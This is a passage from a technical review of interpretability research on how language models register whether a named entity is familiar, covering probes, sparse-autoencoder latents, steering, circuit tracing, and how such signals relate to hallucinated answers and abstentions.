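| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

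The second-best unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B did better, with 9 of 10. The Gemma tests used a steering strength of 100, at most about a quarter of the strength in the refusal experiment, so the effect on attention doesn't depend on extreme steering. If less information about the name reaches the end of the prompt, the answer depends more on the question alone.

### Whether the signal comes in degrees

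These SAE latents can't show whether recognition is a yes-or-no signal or a graded one. Each latent stays at exactly zero until its input passes a threshold, and the separation score records only whether the latent is above zero. A signal that varied smoothly would therefore look closer to yes-or-no than it is.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested whether this signal varies by degree, using 1,440 real and invented Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of the four groups had 300 real entities, spread evenly over ten levels of popularity on Polish Wikipedia, and 60 invented ones. Twelve models received short questions in Polish such as "Who is X?". For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the most popular 30% of real entities from invented ones, using the activations at the last token of the question, before the model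 had written anything. The probe's score for each remaining real entity then served as a measure of how familiar it was to the model.

If familiarity comes in degrees, this score should rise with popularity. Brzezinka measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives averages over the four types of entity:

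| Model family | Polish training | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (4 models) | from the start | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (3 models) | added to existing models | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (2 models) | no special emphasis | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (3 models) | no special emphasis | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Training on Polish text mattered more than size. The largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.35 for a Bielik model with 1.5 billion. After Polish training, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one PLLuM model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another.

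The low figures for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 don't show that recognition is all-or-nothing in those models. They may have seen too little about most of these entities for differences in Polish popularity to matter, and their signal might still vary smoothly for entities well known in English. Their probes could still distinguish real entities from invented ones, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 across the largest model in each family. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so spelling could explain much of this success but not all.

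An average score that rises with popularity doesn't prove that the signal for any one entity comes in degrees. If each name were either stored or not, and more popular names were more likely to be stored, the average would rise smoothly even though each individual signal was on or off. The distribution of scores among entities of similar popularity would be stronger evidence, since an on-or-off signal would produce two clusters.

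### Changing familiarity in small steps

The steering experiment gives some further evidence for a quantity. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four largest models that ever refused to answer, so Brzezinka used it to test 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. The familiarity direction was the average activation for the well-known athletes minus the average for the other two groups, at layer 30. Brzezinka added it at 13 strengths, in both directions, and counted the refusals:

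| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar (+8) | Towards unfamiliar (−24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | 0% | not given |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not given |

When Brzezinka steered the obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar", the model fluently made up biographies for them. Refusal rates changed steadily as the steering got stronger. If every name in a group had the same on-or-off signal and nothing else differed, all the group's answers should have changed at about the same steering strength. The steady change suggests that some names were closer to the point of refusal than others, though the names could also have differed in ways unrelated to familiarity.

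These pushes were much smaller than those in the Gemma 2 study. A strength of 8 adds a vector about 13% as long as the residual stream vector, and a strength of −24 adds one about 39% as long. But Brzezinka applied them at every token, including those the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate the signal the model computes when it first reads the name.

Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal, but at the strengths in the table they made every output incoherent. This is a weak control because an incoherent output can't count as a refusal. It shows that an arbitrary direction doesn't cause refusals, but it doesn't rule out that meaningful directions other than familiarity do.

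A separate direction at layer 44, calculated from refused and answered questions, also affected refusals. Pushing against it lowered the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing along it had no effect on well-known ones. This direction was almost perpendicular to the familiarity direction (cosine −0.14), so the familiarity direction isn't simply a refusal direction.

The study is a preprint by one author and is still under review. The steering experiments cover one model and one type of entity, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to derive it. However, directions built from some of the athletes separated the rest almost as well. The preprint is also inconsistent in places. For example, its discussion lists a test on new entities in a second language as future work, although an earlier section reports the results. An independent replication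 would be especially useful for the link with Polish training, because the twelve models come from four families and so are not twelve independent cases.

### Name frequency, stored facts and correct answers

A recognition signal could reflect how often a name appeared in training, how many facts the model stored about it, or whether the model's answer will be correct. These are hard to separate because models usually store more facts about frequent names and answer more questions about them correctly.

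An earlier study tried to predict accuracy from the name alone. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used 3,472 entities with about five questions each. They gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the activations at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. From this average $z$, a probe predicted the share of questions that the model would answer correctly:

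$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z),$$

where $\theta$ is a vector of trained weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Across six models from 2019 to 2023, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy on new entities. Similar probes predicted the share of correct claims in written biographies, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. Wikipedia page views correlated much less, at most 0.32 for questions and about 0.37 for biographies. This seems to show that the probe measures more than popularity, though raw page views are a weak measure because a few extremely popular pages dominate the correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views instead, popularity almost matched the probe for biographies by Vicuna 13B (0.65 against 0.66), but the probe was still ahead in every other comparison.

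They also trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about selected entities. The probe's scores for those entities rose, while scores for others tended to fall. The entities' real-world popularity hadn't changed, so the signal must depend on what the particular model has learned. But the training added both mentions of the names and facts about them, and either could have raised the scores. Training a model on many sentences that mention a name without saying anything about it would separate the two effects.

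Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped predict wrong answers in two models after accounting for page views and entity type. This again suggests that the signal reflects more than popularity, although page views are only a rough guide to how often a name appeared in a model's training text.

The evidence that the signal tracks correctness is weaker. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject. In their examples, a model with no facts about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is also wrong, but it may have drawn on a real association between his name and the city, which often appear together in training text.

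Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking attention from the subject's tokens and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The researchers then tested several methods of detecting errors, including methods that use the model's internal activations. For Llama 3, these methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. The activations at the subject's tokens were also about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors.

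Some of this similarity follows from how the researchers defined the groups. They classed errors as associated if they depended strongly on the subject, as correct answers tend to, so similar attention patterns are expected. But they found the same similarity when they disturbed activations they hadn't used to sort the errors, at the subject's tokens and at the last token.

A detector can therefore score well on an ordinary test and still miss errors about familiar people. Suppose its AUROC is 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones. Because 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, the detector's overall AUROC would be about 0.85. It would do worse in use if people mostly asked about famous subjects, because associated errors made up about 29% of all errors in the most popular group of subjects, compared with about 1% in the least popular group.

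Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict errors rather than unknown names. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they compared activations just before correct and incorrect answers. The best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text, for example on a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. This latent seems to represent missing information in general. It is somewhat related to accuracy but is far from a reliable test of truth.

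### Detecting invented entities in longer answers

Most of these experiments read the signal before the model answers. But a model writing a long answer can introduce people, books or places that the question never mentioned. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag hallucinated ones token by token as the model wrote.

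On long answers, linear probes reached an AUROC above 0.85, and probes trained together with a LoRA adapter exceeded 0.89. The entropy of the model's predictions reached only 0.74 and 0.71 on the two main models. The task was easier for short trivia answers, where the LoRA probes exceeded 0.96 and entropy also did well for one of the models.

Probes with these scores still make many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine entities, the better probes caught about two thirds of the invented ones. If a long answer named 90 genuine entities and 10 invented ones, such a probe would flag about 9 genuine and 7 invented ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

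The researchers trained the probes on examples they had labelled as supported or invented, so the probes could use any pattern that helps distinguish the two. Their success doesn't show that they rely on the familiarity signal in Gemma 2. An invented book title may be unfamiliar, but when a real book is attributed to the wrong author, both the title and the author are familiar, as with Obama and Chicago.

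### Knowing a fact and having seen a text

A name can appear many times in a model's training data without the model storing a usable fact about it. A model can also answer questions about a famous person even if a particular article about them was not in that data. Deciding whether a specific text was in the training data is a separate problem called membership inference.

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2-7B that could distinguish passages from before the end of its training from later ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.78. But the two sets of passages differ in date, so the probes may also have picked up newer subject matter. A classifier given only the words did much worse, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also compared conversations that developers had used to train the open model Tulu 3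 with others they had left out from the same collections. Here the probes reached only 0.55 on one collection and 0.61 on the other, so any trace of having seen a particular conversation was faint.

Dai and colleagues also distinguished information that is present in the activations from information that the model's output makes available. At each layer $\ell$, they compared how well two methods predict the next token of a text:

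$$D(\ell) = L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{probe}}(\ell), \qquad U(\ell) = L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{model}}(\ell).$$

$L_{\text{null}}$ is the prediction error from token frequencies alone, $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the error of a trained probe, and $L_{\text{model}}$ is the error from applying the model's own final matrix directly to that layer. $D$ therefore measures information that a probe can find, while $U$ measures information already in a form the model can output.

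Ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions to some mathematics problems raised both measures more for those problems than for held-out ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reconstructing the solutions mainly affected $U$. The same text can therefore affect the two measures differently depending on the training method.

In another experiment, the model was rewarded almost entirely for its final answer. Its accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on 64 training problems but fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 held-out problems. A standard membership test, which checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the written solutions, remained at chance. The same test reached an AUROC of 0.91 after two rounds of fine-tuning on the solutions. Training on a problem can therefore change how a model performs on it without making its written solution more familiar by this measure.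 These experiments used mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about names and facts.

### Misspelt names, obscure people and missing details

The misspelling "Michael Joordan" is only an illustration, because Ferrando and colleagues don't report how often misspelt names activate the unknown latent, or whether the model could still name the sport. A proper test would vary the number and position of the errors and record both the latent's activation and the model's answer. A correct answer while the unknown latent was active would show that the model can recall a fact about an entity without recognising the name in the prompt.

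Researchers have tested obscure real people much more thoroughly. The unknown players in Ferrando and colleagues' data are obscure real people, and Brzezinka tested such people separately from invented names. Gemma-4-12B refused 81% of questions about obscure real athletes and 64% of questions about invented ones. The groups were small enough that this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model treated real people as more familiar just because they exist. In the larger set of Polish entities, refusals were less common for real entities (44% of answers) than for invented ones (62%), but the real entities included popular ones.

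In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other entities, and judged recognition from the answers alone. A model counted as recognising an entity only if it stated a specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the question. On average, 40% of the models recognised a working researcher, but only 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 9% recognised a person listed as an author on GPT-5's system card. The rate for invented people was no more than 2%. Because this measure requires recall, it would miss a model that recognised a name but couldn't state anything about it.

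Asking a model whether it knows someone is a poor substitute for either measure. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the unknown direction to prompts about known entities made "yes" less likely, so these answers depend at least partly on the same signal. Li and Shi conclude that models' reports about their own knowledge reflect general expectations from training text rather than what the model itself can recall.

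The hardest case for a recognition signal is a familiar name with a missing detail, because the signal can correctly mark the name as known without indicating whether the model knows the answer. The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied test this case most directly. They also tried to train models to refuse questions the models had answered wrongly while still answering those they had got right. The models learned to refuse 82% of the questions with unassociated errors, but only 33% of those with associated errors.

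## From the recognition signal to an answer or a refusal

A recognition signal can prevent a false answer only if later layers turn it into different first words, such as "I apologize" instead of "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute model that reproduces the outputs of Claude's MLP layers with 30 million features, which play the same role as SAE latents. For each prompt, they graphed which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the first word of the answer.

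### Refusal by default

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the graph showed two competing paths. The word "sport" activated features that promote the names of sports, while a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" promoted an apology. The second path was stronger. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information.

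These features receive input directly from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant. Unfamiliar-name features, which respond to the tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names, add to this input. Both groups of features are active by default, so the circuit does not have to detect that Batkin in particular is unknown. The model answers only if something suppresses these features.

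Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate features for known entities and known answers. These inhibit the "can't answer" features. The model then outputs "Basketball", which both the Jordan features and the general sports features promote.

A small example with invented numbers shows how such a circuit could work. Let $k$ be the strength of the known-entity features, from 0 for Batkin to 1 for Jordan. The unfamiliar-name features $u$ and the "can't answer" features $c$ could follow

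$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2k), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 + u - 4k).$$

$c$ is 3 for Batkin, so the model apologises, and 0 for Jordan. But $c$ is also 0 when $k$ is only 0.5, so a name half as familiar as Jordan's completely removes the tendency to refuse. These formulas don't depend on whether the model has stored the fact the user wants.

The circuit rejects by default, like the additive name-checking network and unlike the subtractive one. This default suits unknown names because there are far too many for a network to learn a separate feature for each.

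### Reversing the outcome

To test the graphs, the researchers changed the strengths of features in Claude itself:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Boost known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes gives a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Boost unfamiliar-name features | Does not refuse |
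| A paper by Josh Batson | Boost known-answer features | Gives a false answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress known-answer features | Eventually refuses |

The circuit may explain why Claude named the wrong paper for Karpathy but declined to name one for Batson. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly, and inhibited the "can't answer" features. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson.

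The "known answer" label may therefore be too strong. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a plausible guess, based on the entity, about which questions the model can answer.

The unsuccessful intervention on the Jordan prompt also counts against the simplest version of the circuit. If unfamiliar-name features promote refusal, boosting them should have made refusal more likely, but it wasn't enough to produce a refusal. More generally, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. Their graphs also take Claude's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why attention moves particular information from the name to the answer.

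### Testing the signal at its natural strength

Most of the successful interventions in Claude needed unnaturally strong changes, as did Ferrando and colleagues' steering of refusals in Gemma 2. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the Gemma latents have the same effect at natural strengths.

They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and the abstention rate rose from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown latent to a high but natural value at the last token of the name. On another 400 questions, this raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When they set the latent at that token to the much higher value that steering reaches, abstention rose by 12 points. The original method also steers the tokens after the name, which may explain most of its larger effect.

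A second test copied values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma 2 2B abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. If a latent carried this whole difference, copying its value from an unknown-entity question into a known-entity question should raise abstention by 27.7 points, and the reverse copy should lower it by as much. Che and Li also tested a direction calculated from the average difference between known and unknown entities, in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of the natural difference that each copy produced or removed:

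| Copied value | From unknown to known | From known to unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown latent, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known latent, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for single latents was clearly different from zero. The test can detect large effects, since a set of 147 grammatical features in a small model accounted for about 95% of the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" in both directions.

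The results for the average directions show why a researcher needs to test both copies. If a model refuses when either of two signals is present, adding one is enough to cause a refusal, but removing one changes nothing while the other remains. Llama's results look like this. If the model needs both signals to refuse, removing either one prevents the refusal, while adding one does little. Gemma's results are closer to this second pattern. Later layers may also compensate for a change at one token, in which case the removal test would underestimate how much the model uses the direction.

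The known latent also did little to help recall. Models answer more questions correctly about "Battlefield Play4Free" than about "BFP4F", though both names refer to the same game. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and increased the known latent's value. Copying the entire residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of the accuracy gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none of it. The latent is therefore a useful indicator of what the model can recall, but the information needed to answer is elsewhere in the vector.

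### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, started from the model's choice of words and worked backwards. They collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of abstention tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all the others, the commit-abstain margin for a question $x$ is

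$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x),$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ just before the model writes its first word. If "Basketball" has a logit of 12 and "Unfortunately" has the highest logit among the abstention tokens, at 9, the margin is 3 and the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

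They measured the margin in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The last column averages their results over the ten models:

| Benchmark | Why some questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions with a margin towards answering |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows, as with future events and unsolved problems | 33% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer | 39% |
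| MuSiQue | One of several necessary documents is missing | 10% |

The overall average was 27%, and individual models ranged from 11% to 41%. These figures don't estimate how often models invent facts about unknown people, because none of the benchmarks specifically tests unknown entities. Two test whether a model notices that a text lacks the answer, which depends on reading rather than recall. The models might use some of the same components to decline questions about unknown entities, but the study doesn't test this.

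The margin still separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had relevant information before they started to write. To find the parts that shape the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate attention head and MLP layer a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the gates:

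1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they added pressure to open every gate. A component whose gate stayed closed received the label "abstention-promoting".
3. Starting again from the first result, they added pressure to close every gate. A component whose gate stayed open received the label "commitment-promoting".

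The circuit excluded components that only followed the pressure. The remaining components made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2% across models. About a quarter were MLP layers and the rest were attention heads.

The labels "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" depend on how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, which may not match the direction in which it pushes. Training opens the gate of any component that adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. An attention head that added 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would push only towards abstention, and only when abstention is right, but its gate would tend to stay open, so it would be labelled commitment-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of the opposite mismatch, in which a component that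 adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is labelled abstention-promoting, although it always pushes towards answering.

### Early commitment and late correction

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is approximately the sum of the components' contributions, and researchers can track the running total through the layers. On unanswerable questions, this total rose towards answering over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply below zero if the model abstained, but if the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers and fell too late to change the outcome.

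This pattern is the better evidence for late correction because it doesn't rely on the two labels. However, it is based only on how early outputs affect the final choice of words, so it may miss other purposes that early layers serve. The labelled components show a similar order. The circuits contained about equal numbers of each type overall, but in the first 60% of layers, every model had more commitment-promoting components than abstention-promoting ones, and two models had no abstention-promoting components.

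Amplifying the two groups had unequal effects. With outputs up to three times their normal size, either group shifted the balance in the expected direction:

| Amplified group | False answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the abstention-promoting group prevented some false answers, but it increased needless abstentions by almost as much. The model became more cautious, but not much better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

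With much stronger amplification, the commitment-promoting group almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but the abstention-promoting group never eliminated false answers. Amplifying it 1,000 times had nearly the same effect as amplifying it 100 times. This plateau follows from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the next layer. If $R$ is the existing stream and $h$ is the amplified output, then for a large factor $\alpha$,

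$$\frac{R + \alpha h}{\lVert R + \alpha h \rVert} \approx \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Once $h$ dominates the stream, increasing it further changes nothing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting components can correct a lean towards answering but can't guarantee abstention by themselves. However, a stream consisting almost entirely of one component's output is far from any natural state, so this result has the same weakness as very strong steering.

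Surprisingly, removing the commitment-promoting group changed far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), and lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. If the group only promoted answers, removing it should have shifted decisions towards abstaining. The labelling method could explain this result, because it allows the group to include components that push unanswerable questions towards abstention. The study therefore supports late correction more strongly than competition between two groups with opposite effects.

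### Three ways to a false answer

A model may give a false answer because its recognition signal is wrong, because the signal is right but doesn't determine whether the model answers or refuses, or because the model has stored facts about the entity but not the requested attribute.

In the interventions on Batkin and Batson, making an unknown name look known was enough to produce an invented answer. Showing that the same error causes invented answers without intervention is harder. In Che and Li's tests, the unknown latent in Gemma ranked unknown entities above known ones with an AUROC of only 0.745, so it is often wrong, but the model may represent the distinction more accurately elsewhere. A convincing case would need an unknown name that several good internal measures wrongly classify as known, and a correction, of a size that occurs naturally, that makes the model abstain. None of these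 studies provides both.

More direct evidence shows that correct signals can fail to prevent false answers. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two sets perfectly. The model still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about things that don't exist.

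Names like Norlandia look made up, so the probe could have relied partly on spelling. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separated well-known real entities from obscure ones almost perfectly. They then compared the direction that distinguishes real from invented entities with a direction that promotes refusals. The two were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.06). Adding the first direction to the residual stream made refusals rarer, so the model encoded the distinction in a form that didn't lead to refusal.

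A second version of the comparison gave a cosine of 0.12, but it is less informative because the researchers built both directions from hand-picked opening words. For example, they used "It" as a sign of caution for one direction and of compliance for the other. Similar comparisons in four models gave cosines between 0.12 and 0.20, although Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented entity. A small cosine therefore doesn't predict whether a model will refuse. In Llama, information about whether an entity exists must reach the output in a way these directions don't capture.

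"Overruled" can therefore describe two situations. In the pattern Nguyen and colleagues found, pressure to abstain reaches the output but is too weak or arrives too late. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, the detectable signal may hardly reach the output. Strengthening an existing connection could help in the first situation, but the second may need a new connection.

The Karpathy case and the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied are evidence of the third failure, which doesn't require a faulty recognition signal. Word order also makes it harder for the signal to prevent such errors. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words that specify the requested attribute come after "Jordan", so the signal at "Jordan" can't depend on that attribute, and any check for it has to happen at a later position. In the Karpathy prompt, the request for a paper came before the name,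 so the model could have combined the two at the name, but it still gave a false answer.

A false answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the model lacks one fact about an entity it knows or has wrongly registered an unfamiliar entity as known. To distinguish these failures, a researcher could ask several questions about the same entity and measure the recognition signal each time. If the signal was strong and the model answered the other questions correctly, that would suggest it lacked only the one fact. If the signal was just as strong but every answer was wrong, false recognition would be more likely.

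### Using the signal to correct a model

A useful correction must make the model abstain when it lacks the answer but not when it knows it. Ferrando et al. and Brzezinka both found that steering can increase or decrease refusals, but this doesn't by itself make refusals better match the facts the model lacks.

A 2026 workshop paper by Vicentino, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much larger model than Gemma 2 2B. The basic recognition result replicated: the best single SAE latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, and the signal again peaked in the middle layers. A probe reached 0.887, but the confidence intervals overlapped (0.731 to 0.898 for the latent and 0.823 to 0.941 for the probe). The latent's main advantage is therefore that it is easier to interpret, since it doesn't classify entities any better.

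Steering that latent had no effect on how well refusals matched the model's knowledge. Vicentino then removed 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the total. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of removing random sets of the same size, and could have been mistaken for a successful correction. But when another model graded the answers about known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. Vicentino concluded that the intervention causes hallucinations without improving calibration. The low starting accuracy makes the test hard to interpret in detail, but it still shows that a change in refusals can hide a change in accuracy.

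A post on an online forum describes a smaller experiment with the base version of Gemma 2 2B in English and Arabic. The experiment took 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. Adding them at their natural strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 8.7%. Doubling the strength raised it to 12.5%, which made "basketball" the most likely next word, but at five times the natural strength the probability fell to 1.6%.

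In Arabic, adding the equivalent features at natural strength raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%, but doubling them lowered it to 5.2%. That word begins the Arabic names of both basketball and football, so it isn't specific to Jordan's sport. At three times the natural strength or more, words from other languages, such as German and Spanish, appeared. Doubling the Eiffel Tower features in Arabic didn't reverse their effect, but they promoted Dubai, the wrong city the model already favoured for the tower in that language.

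This experiment provides more evidence about copying associations than about recognition, because features unique to the Jordan prompt probably include some that represent basketball, and the base model has no default refusal to suppress. Removing the Jordan features lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, almost the same drop as from removing an equal number of random features. The post covers only a few entities, so its finding of a difference between the languages is tentative.

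Galeone and colleagues had better results with a mixture of their detection direction and a smaller amount of the refusal direction. Adding this mixture to Gemma raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora. It caused one false refusal among 55 questions about real things. Mixing the directions may not have been necessary, since in an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the detection direction alone produced 17 refusals and the mixture 18.

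Steering can't supply a fact that the model hasn't stored. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that occur even though the model has the relevant knowledge from those caused by a lack of it. Steering reduced the first kind but not the second, and it lowered accuracy by no more than 7% on questions the model had previously answered correctly. When the fact is missing, the only useful change is to make the model abstain instead of answering falsely.

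Nguyen and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate network to decide whether the model should abstain, based on how much each of the circuit's components contributed to the margin. This network made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did, and reduced abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that used components from outside the circuit gained almost nothing.

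Part of the gain may come from choosing a better cut-off. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's margin ranked the MuSiQue questions well (AUROC 0.875), but its decisions were right only 62% of the time because the margin favoured abstaining on most of the answerable ones. Moving the cut-off away from zero would have corrected many of these errors without a new network. An existing detector that reads the full activations also came close, averaging about 79% accuracy. On two benchmarks that the new network hadn't trained on, its advantage over the margin averaged 6.9 points.

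A separate network has to run alongside the language model every time it answers. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues) instead trains the effect of steering into the model's weights, so the trained model needs no monitoring or added directions while it writes.

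## How training creates stored facts and the readiness to reject

Methods like CASAL adjust a model that already stores facts and responds differently to familiar names. Both abilities come from earlier training. Some of the first evidence on how training produces stored items came from a network with only two hidden dimensions.

### Storing examples or learning features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, gave a small network inputs made of 10,000 possible features. Each feature was absent with a probability of 0.999, so a typical input had about ten active ones. The network had to squeeze the input $x$ into two numbers and rebuild it from them:

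$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The two numbers in $h$ are the coordinates of a point in a plane, so the researchers could plot what the network had learned. With few training examples, the network spaced the examples evenly around a circle, so five would form a regular pentagon. The directions for individual features looked disordered. With many thousands of examples, the pattern reversed. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. With intermediate numbers of examples, neither pattern was clear, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell, a phenomenon called double descent.

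Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same regimes, although in his networks general features took over at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. He found that the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. Repeating an example could also lead the network to memorise it. In a set of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times took one of the five places in the plane that general features would otherwise have filled.

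This network only has to rebuild its input, so with enough data a general feature is nearly always a better use of space than a stored example. But no general feature predicts a person's birthday, so a model has to store each one, however much data it has about other people. The effect of repetition is the main finding that carries over to facts.

Networks can also store exceptions without losing general rules. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The networks first learned to add, and gave the correct sum even for the corrupted examples. They memorised the wrong answers only later. Even then, an intermediate layer still favoured the correct first digit in about half of the corrupted sums, and the last layer replaced it with the memorised one.

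### A plateau before the first facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a transformer with 44 million parameters as it learned about invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer. The researchers withheld some sentence templates for each person and tested the model on those, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a sentence from training.

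They compared the model's prediction error with a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the error of a model that has learned how common each attribute value is but nothing about any individual. For 100 equally common university subjects, the baseline is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

The model reached the baseline very early. By then it had learned that a city follows "is a native of", and which cities are likely, without linking any of them to a person. Its error then stayed at the baseline for a long time, until the model began to learn about individuals. This plateau lasted longer for larger populations. On the researchers' fitted curve, doubling the number of people made it about 75% longer.

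Attention was changing during the plateau, although the error barely moved. To show that this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues saved snapshots of a model at different points in training, then trained a new model from scratch with its attention patterns fixed to those of one snapshot. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, because they concentrated on the words that indicate the type of attribute and gave little weight to the name.

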